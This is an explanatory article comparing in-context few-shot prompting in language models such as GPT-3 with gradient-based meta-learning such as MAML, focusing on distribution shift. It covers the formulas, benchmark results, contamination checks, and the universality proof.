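# In-context few-shot learning and gradient-based meta-learning under distribution shift

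## Two ways to learn a new task from a few examples

Few-shot learning means teaching a machine-learning system a new task from a handful of worked examples, where ordinary training would use thousands. Two methods for this are in-context learning and gradient-based meta-learning. In in-context learning, a large language model receives the examples as part of its input text, and its weights (the numbers set during training, often billions of them) do not change. In gradient-based meta-learning, a system trains beforehand on many small tasks so that a few steps of gradient descent will fit its weights to a new one. Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error.

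The best-known example of in-context few-shot learning is GPT-3, the language model with 175 billion weights that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The best-known example of gradient-based meta-learning is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) presented in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Both do well when the new task resembles what the system trained on. It is much less clear which should hold up better under distribution shift, when the test data or the task itself comes from a different distribution than in training.

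### Labelling film reviews, twice

Take five film reviews, each with the label "positive" or "negative", and a sixth without one.

One way to label the sixth review is to write all six reviews and the five known labels as a single text for a language model to continue. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses a layout in which each review follows the word "Input" and each label follows the word "Sentiment", and the text stops where the sixth label should go. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the answer is "Positive" if that word gets more probability than "Negative". This procedure is called few-shot prompting, and each of the five labelled reviews is called a demonstration. Prompting does not change the model's weights.

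Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) did the same job with gradient steps in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*. They added the phrase "It was ___." to each review and used RoBERTa-large, a language model that fills in blanks, to predict either "great" or "terrible". The loss on a labelled review is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct word. Gradient steps lower that loss, and afterwards the examples are no longer needed because whatever the model learned from them is in its weights. With 16 examples per class, this method reached 92.7% accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences. The more usual method, which attaches a new, untrained classifier to the model, reached 81.4% with the same number of examples. With the two words swapped, so that "terrible" stood for a good film, the fill-in-the-blank method still reached 83.2%.

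The two methods differ in how sensitive they are to the order of the examples. Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 four film-review demonstrations and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, about chance, to 93.4%, partly because the model tends to repeat the last label it saw. A gradient step on the average loss over the same reviews is the same in any order. Fine-tuning results still vary with which few examples are drawn, so Gao and colleagues averaged over five random draws.

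### The inner loop and the outer loop

Both routes build on earlier training. GPT-3's weights come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of web pages, books and encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning continues training those weights on data for one task. Brown and colleagues report that this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, which is why it is interesting that a model can do anything useful with five.

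Meta-learning has two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the system to one task, and the outer loop changes the system so that the inner loop works better across many tasks. In MAML both loops are explicit. The outer loop draws a batch of tasks, and for each one the inner loop takes a gradient step on a few examples. The outer loop then measures the adapted model's error on other examples from each task and adjusts the starting weights to reduce it.

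Brown and colleagues used the same vocabulary for GPT-3, with pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop. Web text is full of small tasks, such as lists of corrected spellings or phrases beside their translations, and a model that picks up the pattern partway down a list predicts the rest better. Quaedvlieg's *CS-330 Lecture 3*, notes on a Stanford course that Finn taught in 2023, therefore classifies GPT-3 as a "black-box" meta-learner. The parallel is loose in one respect, because nobody designed GPT-3's training tasks and so nobody has a list of them. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it met in pretraining, a distinction that matters when the task is unfamiliar.

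### The two predictors as formulas

Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, wrote both kinds of learner as functions of the same two things: the task's labelled examples $D = (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_K, y_K)$ and a new input $x^*$. A context-based meta-learner, the family to which a prompted language model belongs, predicts

$$y^* = g(D, x^*; \varphi)$$

Here $g$ is the whole network and $\varphi$ its weights, which stay fixed at test time. For the film reviews, $D$ is the five labelled reviews, $x^*$ is the sixth, and $y^*$ is its label. MAML predicts

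$$y^* = f(x^*; \, \theta - \alpha \nabla L(D, \theta))$$

where $f$ is an ordinary network that takes only the new review as input. The starting weights are $\theta$, $L(D, \theta)$ is the average loss on the five examples, $\nabla L$ is its gradient with respect to $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The examples reach the prediction only through the change they make to the weights. For several inner steps, repeat the update.

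The outer loop chooses $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_\theta \sum_j L\big(D'_j, \; \theta - \alpha \nabla L(D_j, \theta)\big)$$

The index $j$ runs over the training tasks, $D_j$ contains the examples used for adaptation in the inner loop, and $D'_j$ contains further examples of the same task. The outer loop optimises the starting weights to minimise the loss after the inner gradient step. A context-based learner has a similar outer objective, but it replaces the updated network with the prediction $g(D_j, x; \varphi)$, which is computed without a gradient step.

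The procedure $g$ can be anything that training produces, while MAML always runs gradient descent from a learned starting point. Finn and Levine proved that this restriction does not reduce the expressive power of a deep enough network, as long as the order of the examples is not supposed to matter. The restriction is also the argument for MAML under distribution shift, because gradient descent is a reasonable way to learn tasks the outer loop never saw, while $g$ is not guaranteed to be.

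### Why the outer loop needs second derivatives

Call the adapted weights for a task $\theta'_j = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(D_j, \theta)$. By the chain rule, the gradient that the outer loop needs is

$$\nabla_\theta L(D'_j, \theta'_j) = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L(D_j, \theta)\big)\, \nabla L(D'_j, \theta'_j)$$

The last factor is an ordinary gradient at the adapted weights. The bracket is needed because moving the starting point does not move the adapted point by the same amount. The inner gradient changes with the starting point, and the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2 L$ measures that change. With several inner steps, there is one such bracket per step. Software never writes the matrix out, since an extra backward pass gives its product with a vector, but a long inner loop still takes a lot of compute and memory. *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026) attributes this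 to both the second-order terms and the many intermediate activations that must be stored.

First-order MAML replaces the bracket with the identity matrix $I$. It adapts to the task, computes the ordinary gradient at the adapted weights, and applies that gradient to the starting weights, as though changing the starting weights changed the adapted weights by the same amount. Finn and colleagues tested it on MiniImagenet, where the system must tell five new kinds of object apart from one picture of each. It scored 48.07% against 48.70% for full MAML, a gap well inside the error bars, and made the network computation about a third faster. They suggested that the second derivatives are small because networks of this type are close to linear locally. However, Finn (2018), in *Learning to Learn with Gradients*, reported that first-order MAML did not work at all for few-shot imitation learning,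 where a robot has to copy a demonstrated behaviour. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes an irreducible bias in first-order MAML's outer gradient.

A model with a single weight is enough to show the bias. Suppose task A has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and task B the loss $\tfrac{9}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, so the best weight is 0 for A and 1 for B, and B's loss is nine times as steep. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one inner step covers 10% of the distance to A's best weight and 90% of the distance to B's. Three ways of choosing the start give three different answers:

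| How the start is chosen | Starting weight | Total loss before the step | Total loss after one step on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss as it stands | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| MAML | 0.1 | 3.65 | 0.04 |

MAML's initialization is close to A, which a single gradient step can hardly reach, and MAML relies on the inner loop to reach B. Before adaptation, this initialization performs by far the worst of the three. First-order MAML converges to a point halfway between A and B, and more training would not change this.

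### Fine-tuning, meta-learned fine-tuning and prompting

The top row of that table is ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Like MAML, it takes a few gradient steps on a few examples at test time, but it learns the starting weights differently. Pretraining optimizes the weights to predict well before any fine-tuning, and Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) noted in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* that this doesn't guarantee a good starting point for fine-tuning.

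Finn and colleagues illustrate MAML with sine curves of random height and phase. Each curve is a task, and the learner sees ten points on it. The curves average to a flat line at zero, so a network trained on all of them together learns to output zero and little else. MAML's starting network also outputs roughly zero, but its internal features allow gradient steps on the ten points to turn the flat line into the right curve. In their experiments, a conventionally pretrained network given only five points overfitted them badly.

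*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast in language modelling. Its models use a form of test-time training, taking gradient steps on the text they have just processed, with the next words as labels. In a small transformer without its attention layers, which therefore had no other memory of earlier words, these steps helped only slightly after ordinary pretraining, but after meta-learning the network performed almost as well as a transformer with full attention. In later models with 3 billion weights, the inner loop updates only one kind of layer, in the last quarter of the network, partly because updating the attention layers made outer training unstable.

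*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and freezes the whole base model, so both loops train only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter). The inner loop learns from eight earlier attempts at a single question instead of labelled examples. The training questions were all mathematics. On graduate-level science questions where at most three of the eight attempts were right, the method scored 64.6% with a 4-billion-weight model, while the best method that put the attempts in the prompt scored 30.8%. This is decent evidence that a meta-learned update can beat prompting outside its training subject, at least in small models, which handle eight long attempts in a prompt poorly.

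Prompting does not change the model's weights. Most experiments on language models compare it with ordinary fine-tuning, so even when prompting does better, they don't show how well fine-tuning would have done from an initialization meta-learned for the same gradient steps.

### What can change between training and test

Under input shift, the task stays the same but the inputs change. For example, the prompt or the gradient step might use five labelled film reviews, while the reviews to be labelled are about kitchen appliances. The labels "good" and "bad" keep their meanings. Gao and colleagues used the same phrase and the same two label words for film reviews and customer reviews.

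Under task shift, the new task falls outside the range of the training tasks. For example, a meta-learner trained only on sentiment tasks might have to sort questions by whether the answer is a person, a place or a number. Researchers can check for task shift in MAML by looking at the list of training tasks, but they mostly have to guess when a model was trained on much of the web.

Distribution shift is easiest to define when every task is a linear function. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), a task is a vector of coefficients, and the examples are points on the corresponding linear function. Task shift means that the coefficients come from a new distribution, and covariate shift means that the input points do. Query shift means that the final question comes from a different distribution than the examples in the prompt, as with the appliances. "Input shift"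 covers both covariate shift and query shift. The simple transformer analyzed in the paper handles task shift easily but does not fully handle covariate shift.

Another difficulty arises when a test asks about learned material in a new form. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught models made-up facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then tested them on the reverse, that glon are less dangerous than femp. The test requires no new fact or skill, but a learner can still fail it if it stored the sentence without the relation.

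The result can depend on how the shift is built. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on invented languages, each with an exact grammar that determines whether a string belongs to it. Across 18 open models, fine-tuning was generally better on the language used for training. The two methods did equally well on other languages, and both generalised only to those close to the original. They also found that fine-tuning generalised better out of distribution on MNLI, a standard English dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

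### Consistency, cost and robustness

Three criteria matter for choosing between the approaches. The first is consistency. A consistent learner reaches the right answer on any task, even one unlike its training tasks, given enough data.

Compute is harder to compare with a single number because the methods use it at different stages. Ghosh and colleagues compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. Fine-tuning uses the most compute during training, while prompting uses the most at inference, because the model processes the examples along with the question. MAML also needs compute for its outer loop before either stage.

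Robustness to shift is how much performance remains after each of the changes above, and it is surprisingly difficult to measure fairly. Ghosh and colleagues trace much of the disagreement in earlier work to unequal comparisons. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning gave the two methods models of different sizes or different numbers of examples. Some that favoured prompting had fine-tuned for as little as one pass over the data.

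## GPT-3's few-shot results

Most claims about few-shot prompting go back to the GPT-3 scores that Brown and colleagues published in 2020. The comparison was unequal because GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was given a few dozen examples, while the fine-tuned models were much smaller and had trained on many thousands. The scores are therefore good evidence of how much a frozen model can learn from its input, but weak evidence about which method handles distribution shift better.

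### The 2020 design

Brown and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion weights, each on 300 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The name "GPT-3" on its own usually refers to the largest. Every model could read at most 2,048 tokens at once, which typically left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested each model in three conditions, all without changing its weights. The zero-shot prompt contained an instruction but no demonstrations, the one-shot prompt added one demonstration, and the few-shot prompt contained as many demonstrations as fit or as worked best. For each test question, the paper usually drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training set. Where a dataset had a separate development set, the paper tried several numbers of demonstrations on it and used the best number for the final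 test. On multiple-choice tasks, the model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability.

The demonstrations and the test questions therefore came from the same dataset. The design included no case like a prompt of film reviews followed by a question about a kitchen appliance.

### Scores beside fine-tuned models

SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-comprehension tasks, allows the most direct comparison. GPT-3 received 32 demonstrations per task, while BERT-Large, which has 355 million weights, was fine-tuned in the usual way on about 125,000 examples. The table gives the overall score and five of the tasks, in per cent.

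| Task | GPT-3, 32 demonstrations | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE overall | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |
| COPA (pick the likelier cause or effect) | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD (fill in a name missing from a summary) | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| CB (does a passage imply a clause?) | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
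| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four of the eight tasks and came within three points of the best fine-tuned model on two. On the development set, it needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to overtake BERT-Large overall. However, it scored at chance on WiC, and Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task without improving the score.

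GPT-3's weak tasks mostly involve comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture was the cause, because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, while BERT uses the words on both sides. BERT-Large reached 69.6% on WiC by taking gradient steps on examples of the task, so the examples did contain something to learn. GPT-3 saw far fewer of them, and we can't tell from the experiment whether it had too few examples or was unable to use them.

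GPT-3's question-answering results were also mixed. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations and 71.2% with 64, without searching any documents. The best fine-tuned model working from memory scored 60.5%, and a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents scored 68.0%. On Natural Questions, which tends to concern finer details from Wikipedia, demonstrations raised GPT-3's score from 14.6% to 29.9%, still below the 36.6% of the fine-tuned model working from memory.

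On a third set, WebQuestions, the score rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 41.5% few-shot. Brown and colleagues suggested that gains this large may mean the questions, or the expected style of answer, were out of distribution for GPT-3 and that the demonstrations helped it adapt. This is plausible, but they did not independently measure how unusual the questions were, so the low zero-shot score is the only evidence for the shift.

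LAMBADA is the clearest case of demonstrations helping GPT-3 by showing it the form of the answer rather than teaching it a skill. The task is to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 could already predict words, but without demonstrations a language model has no indication that exactly one word should follow, so it gives some probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues wrote the demonstrations as sentences with a blank at the end, and GPT-3 scored 86.4%, compared with 76.2% without demonstrations and 68.0% for the best earlier model. With only one demonstration it scored 72.5%, which is lower than with none.

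### Larger models gain more from examples

Brown and colleagues found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grows with model size. Each cell below gives the percentage score without demonstrations, then with them.

| Task | 125 million weights | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words with cycled letters | 0.6 → 4.6 | 2.6 → 27.7 | 3.7 → 37.9 |
| WebQuestions | 1.8 → 5.5 | 8.2 → 33.5 | 14.4 → 41.5 |
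| SuperGLUE average (development set) | 40.6 → 50.2 | 54.4 → 66.9 | 58.2 → 73.2 |
| Analogies from the SAT college entrance exam | 35.6 → 30.5 | 52.7 → 53.5 | 53.7 → 65.2 |
| TriviaQA | 4.2 → 7.0 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |

The smallest model did worse on analogies when given examples, and its LAMBADA score fell from 42.7% to 22.0%. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models are better meta-learners, and the first four rows are consistent with that.

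On TriviaQA, by contrast, demonstrations added almost 16 points for the 13-billion-parameter model but only 7 for the 175-billion-parameter model, which already answered most of the questions from an instruction alone. Larger models seem to use examples better but also to need them less on tasks they can already do. In 2020 the first effect was usually stronger.

### Invented tasks

The GPT-3 experiments come closest to testing task shift with a group of tasks that Brown and colleagues invented because web text was unlikely to contain them. In five of these, the model had to recover an English word from a distorted version. With letters cycled, "inevitably" becomes "lyinevitab". With symbols inserted, "succession" becomes "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". Two anagram tasks shuffled the letters but kept one or two in place at each end, and the last task reversed the word. The test used the 10,000 most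 frequent medium-length words, with up to 100 demonstrations in the prompt.

| Distortion | No demonstrations | One | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted between letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Anagram, first and last two letters kept | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Letters cycled | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first and last letter kept | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Word reversed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

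GPT-3 could hardly do any of these tasks from an instruction alone, but it did four of them much better with examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues concluded that it actually learns them at test time, though they could not be certain the tasks were absent from the training data.

The failure on reversed words is odd because reversal is the simplest of the five rules to state. GPT-3 receives text as tokens that average about 0.7 of a word, so it has to infer how each token is spelled, but this affects all five tasks. The scores also fall roughly in line with how much of the original letter order survives. Inserting symbols preserves all of it, cycling the letters preserves long runs, and reversing the word preserves none. One reading is that GPT-3 mostly matched fragments to familiar words, and that the demonstrations prompted it to do so. If so, the new tasks relied partly on a skill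 it already had.

GPT-3's accuracy on arithmetic fell as the numbers got longer. Brown and colleagues gave the model 50 solved examples and tested it on 2,000 random problems of each type, written in plain English. It got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit ones, about 25% with four digits and under 10% with five. It also got 98.9% of two-digit subtractions, 94.2% of three-digit subtractions and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right.

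Digit length is a rough measure of how unfamiliar a sum is. There are 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, and many of them must appear on the web, but there are ten billion sums of two numbers below 100,000. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the subtractions. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like failed calculations, such as forgetting to carry a one, so the model was doing more than looking up answers. But longer sums also need more steps, and a learner could fail on them for that reason even if they were common in its training data. The decline in accuracy with length therefore can't be attributed to distribution shift alone.

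Brown and colleagues also defined made-up words and had GPT-3 use them in sentences. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 produced the past tense "screeghed". They showed only five completions and did not score them, so this is more an illustration than a result.

### The argument against narrow fine-tuning

Brown and colleagues had reason to expect prompting to generalise better than fine-tuning. A model can more easily exploit spurious correlations (patterns that hold in the training data by accident) when it is more expressive and its training data is narrower. Suppose most negative reviews in a fine-tuning set happen to be about sequels. A large model can lower its loss by treating the word "sequel" as a sign of a negative review. It would then do well on a test set from the same source but badly on reviews of kitchen appliances or good sequels. A high benchmark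 score may therefore exaggerate how well a fine-tuned model does the underlying task.

A prompt with 32 examples does not change the model's weights, so the model has less opportunity to learn the quirks of a dataset. It can still rely on correlations found throughout the pretraining corpus, which are already in the weights, and on accidental patterns in the prompt, such as which label comes last.

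The 2020 experiments did not test this argument. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work, so they had no pair of models that differed only in method. They listed MAML among related approaches but did not compare GPT-3 with it. They also did not measure how much each method's performance dropped when the test data was shifted away from the training data by a known amount.

GPT-3's closest results to a test of distribution shift come from a few datasets of items chosen because language models get them wrong, so shortcuts should fail on them. Fine-tuned models did better on these datasets. On Winogrande, where the model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to, the best fine-tuned model scored 84.6% and GPT-3 scored 77.7%, a wider gap than on the older Winograd test (90.1% against 88.6%). On the three rounds of ANLI, a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another,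 the best earlier results were 73.8%, 50.7% and 48.3%. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2%, and guessing gives about 33%. The fine-tuned models had trained on the same kind of adversarial data and faced little shift, so these results don't refute the argument that fine-tuned models do worse under shift. They do show that GPT-3 struggled with difficult examples even without fine-tuning.

### Learning a task or recognising one

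Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining, but they described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training data contains demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in a new format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the other end, it learns a skill from scratch. They thought word scrambling was probably near that end and that translation could not be.

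GPT-3 scored 19.9 on translating Romanian into English from an instruction alone, 38.6 after one demonstration and 39.5 after 64 (on BLEU, a scale of up to 100 for overlap with a human translation). One pair of sentences is too little to learn Romanian from, so the model must already have been able to translate and needed the demonstration only to identify the task. Two-digit addition shows a similar pattern, with accuracy rising from 76.9% with an instruction alone to 99.6% after one solved sum.

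GPT-3 may have scored well simply because it had seen the test questions in training. Brown and colleagues tried to delete from the training data any passage that shared 13 consecutive words with a test set, but a bug left overlaps in long documents such as books. Training again would have cost too much, so they flagged every test item that still shared a run of words with the training data and recalculated the scores without those items. They flagged more than half the items on a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. The LAMBADA score, for example, fell from 86.4% to 86.0%.

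"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports small drops in GPT-3's scores on two tests after excluding questions flagged as overlapping with its training data. On Winograd, 132 of the 273 questions were in the training data in a different format, and the score without them was 86.2% instead of 88.6%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score dropped by three percentage points. A model 25 times smaller, with much less room to memorise, had a similar drop, so the paper suggests that the flagged questions may have been easier. It leaves out several language-modelling tests because the training data contained nearly all of them.

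These checks ease the concern that GPT-3 memorised the answers, but they cannot show whether it learns a task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one from its training. Even if a particular film review was not in the training data, thousands of other reviews with verdicts attached may have been.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) measures task recognition and task learning separately. It defines task recognition as what a model can do from the inputs and the labels without knowing which label goes with which input. For example, film reviews next to the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the input-label pairs. To isolate it, the paper replaces the labels with characters that have no clear meaning, assigned at random for each prompt, and uses a template that reveals nothing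 about the task. A model can then succeed only by working out from the pairs which character stands for which label.

The opposite manipulation keeps the labels but scrambles which inputs they are paired with. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, recount that Min and colleagues did this and found little loss in performance on several classification tasks. *When Context Sticks* (2026) infers from this that demonstrations may help by identifying the possible labels and the prompt format, as well as by giving correct answers. On familiar classification tasks, then, much of the apparent learning from examples is recognition of a task the model already knows.

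Both abilities exist and seem to rely on different parts of the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Disabling one set of heads destroyed the model's ability to recognise the task's labels, while disabling another mainly reduced how often it chose the right label. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning is worse where the competition is stronger.

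The distinction between recognizing a task and learning one matters for distribution shift because recognition works only on tasks that pretraining covered. In the setting where every task is a vector of coefficients, the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) defines true in-context learning as success on a vector that was not among the pretraining tasks. By that standard, high scores on sentiment or translation are very weak evidence of in-context learning, and GPT-3's most relevant results are on unscrambling words.

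Brown and colleagues compared their method most closely to RL², a 2016 meta-learning method for reinforcement learning. RL² is a context-based meta-learner, meaning that its network adapts to a task through activations that carry information from one time step to the next. GPT-3 therefore shares the weakness of such learners, which is that training may produce a network that only recognizes the training tasks, not one that can learn new tasks in general.

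### What demonstrations add to newer models

GPT-3's scores are now mainly of historical interest. The model was trained only to continue text, so demonstrations served partly to show it what the user wanted. Newer models are trained to follow instructions, which makes it more important to know how much examples add when a model can already do the task. GPT-3's TriviaQA results had already raised this question in 2020.

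In mathematics, adding worked examples to the prompt often gives no benefit. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested open models of up to 72 billion weights on school and competition problems, with and without worked examples. The examples seemed to help at first because the scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer. Models without examples put their answer in a box as instructed but sometimes wrote more numbers after it, so correct answers could be marked wrong. After the scoring was corrected, an instruction to reason step by step matched or beat eight worked examples in most cases, and trailed by only about 0.2 points in the others. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" hardly affected the largest model. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, still gained a lot from examples.

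Examples can lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open models worked solutions to similar problems, written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% and three examples by up to 35%. On graduate-level science questions, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8%. AIME has only thirty questions, so a small drop on it is weak evidence, but accuracy fell for every model on both tests.

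Part of the trouble was that the model copied details from the examples that did not fit the new problem. One example problem split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18. Given a question about divisibility by 22 that used the same digits, the model reused the sum of 18, although the new problem needed a different condition. In other cases it failed to extract a method that would have transferred. Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model compare the two problems, write down which techniques carry over, and then solve the new problem without the example in view. This raised GPT-4.1 from 34% to 48% on AIME, so the examples did contain useful information that plain prompting made poor use of.

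Simple classification gives less consistent results. Dwivedi and Soni had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, which they named in the instruction. They scored the models by macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall, weights each topic equally and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
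| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Two of the five did best with no examples. The experimental design probably contributed to the sharp drops, because the examples appeared in order of topic, and one or two examples can't cover four topics. Both would hurt a model that favours the labels it has just read. The table is better evidence that a few examples can mislead a capable model than that they generally do.

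Demonstrations still help when the model cannot do the task without them. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that worked examples raised the average ROC-AUC across models from 0.552 to 0.648, which is still poor. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the disease above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing. The same kind of written rationale had failed as a training target for fine-tuning, so it was more useful in the prompt.

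Few-shot demonstrations can also help with tasks that exist only in the prompt. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new knowledge from a supplied text and apply it. GPT-5.1, the best model in its February 2026 results, solved 23.7% of the tasks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) studied a small version of the problem. The model received a random walk across a hidden grid of fruit names, written as a list, and had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Models do badly at this without demonstrations, but accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations on all five grid shapes. Each demonstration was a complete solved case with the fruits in different places, so none contained the answer.

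A simple classifier could recover the layout of the grid from the models' internal activations equally well with no demonstrations and with 32, so the demonstrations did not help the models build their map. But the harm to predictions from deleting the map, relative to deleting something random, was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations. The models already had the information, and the demonstrations led them to use it. This differs both from recognising a task seen in pretraining and from learning a mapping from pairs. The setup is closer to meta-learning than a prompt with five labelled reviews is, because each demonstration is a small task with its own data.

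Matsutani and colleagues saw gains from the same kind of prompt on web navigation, the board game Othello and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that each follow their own rule. They scored the puzzles by counting correct squares because the models rarely got a whole grid right. They caution that part of the improvement comes from shortcuts, such as eliminating candidate answers.

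## MAML against recurrent networks on unfamiliar sine curves and characters

The claim that gradient-based meta-learners do better than context-based ones on unfamiliar tasks goes back largely to Finn and Levine. They proved that MAML loses no expressive power, and found that it performed better than two context-based learners on sine curves and handwritten characters unlike those in training.

### Could learning only the starting weights be a limitation?

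Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough. A sufficiently general context-based learner can therefore, in principle, carry out any learning procedure, such as copying the label of the nearest example.

It isn't obvious that MAML could find starting weights that make gradient descent behave like the nearest-example rule. Finn and Levine asked whether a single gradient step is enough to approximate every function of the training examples and the test input.

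The worry is reasonable because one step changes a weight matrix in a very restricted way. For a single training example, the gradient with respect to a weight matrix $W$ is

$$\nabla_W \ell = a\,b^\top$$

where $b$ lists the activations entering the layer and $a$ lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs (before the nonlinearity). A matrix of this form has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. Two layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them, but 200 numbers determine the whole step. With five examples, the step averages five such matrices and has rank five at most.

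Depth gets around this. Suppose a network computes $z = W_1 W_2 \cdots W_N\, u(x)$, where $u(x)$ is a vector of features of the input. The $N$ matrices multiply out to a single matrix, but gradient descent changes each factor separately. If $e$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, one step of size $\alpha$ changes the product by

$$-\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i P_i^\top \, e \, u(x)^\top \, Q_i^\top Q_i$$

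Here $P_i$ is the product of the matrices to the left of $W_i$, and $Q_i$ is the product of those to its right. Finn and Levine drop the terms in $\alpha^2$ and higher powers, assuming that the step is small. Each term in the sum has rank one, and $N$ of them can add up to rank $N$.

This helps only if the terms differ. If every matrix starts as the identity, all $N$ terms equal $e\,u(x)^\top$ and their sum still has rank one at any depth. The starting weights therefore determine both what the network initially computes and how it learns.

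Real networks apply a nonlinear function after each layer. The proof uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof keeps every signal in the $N$ layers non-negative, so ReLU leaves the signals unchanged and the network behaves like the linear one.

### Writing the training set into the weights

The proof chooses starting weights that make the gradient step record the training example in a readable form. For a sine curve with one example, it divides the range of inputs into small cells and assigns one layer to each pair of cells, one for the training input and one for the test input. The weights let a layer contribute only if both inputs fall in its two cells. The matching layer puts the label into its own slot in a long vector of zeros.

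The slot identifies the training and test inputs to within the width of a cell, and the number in it is the label. The last part of the network is a universal approximator, so it can map this vector to any answer.

The sum above treats the training input and the test input symmetrically, so it can't distinguish a training input of 1 and a test input of 2 from the reverse. Finn and Levine solve this by adding one learned input that starts at zero. The gradient step changes it, so the network can encode inputs differently before and after the step.

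With several examples, the vectors are summed. If the labels are classes, the sum gives the number of times each label occurred in each cell. This records everything about the training set except its order, which is why the theorem covers only functions that ignore order. If the labels are numbers, no two examples may share an input, because the sum would merge their labels.

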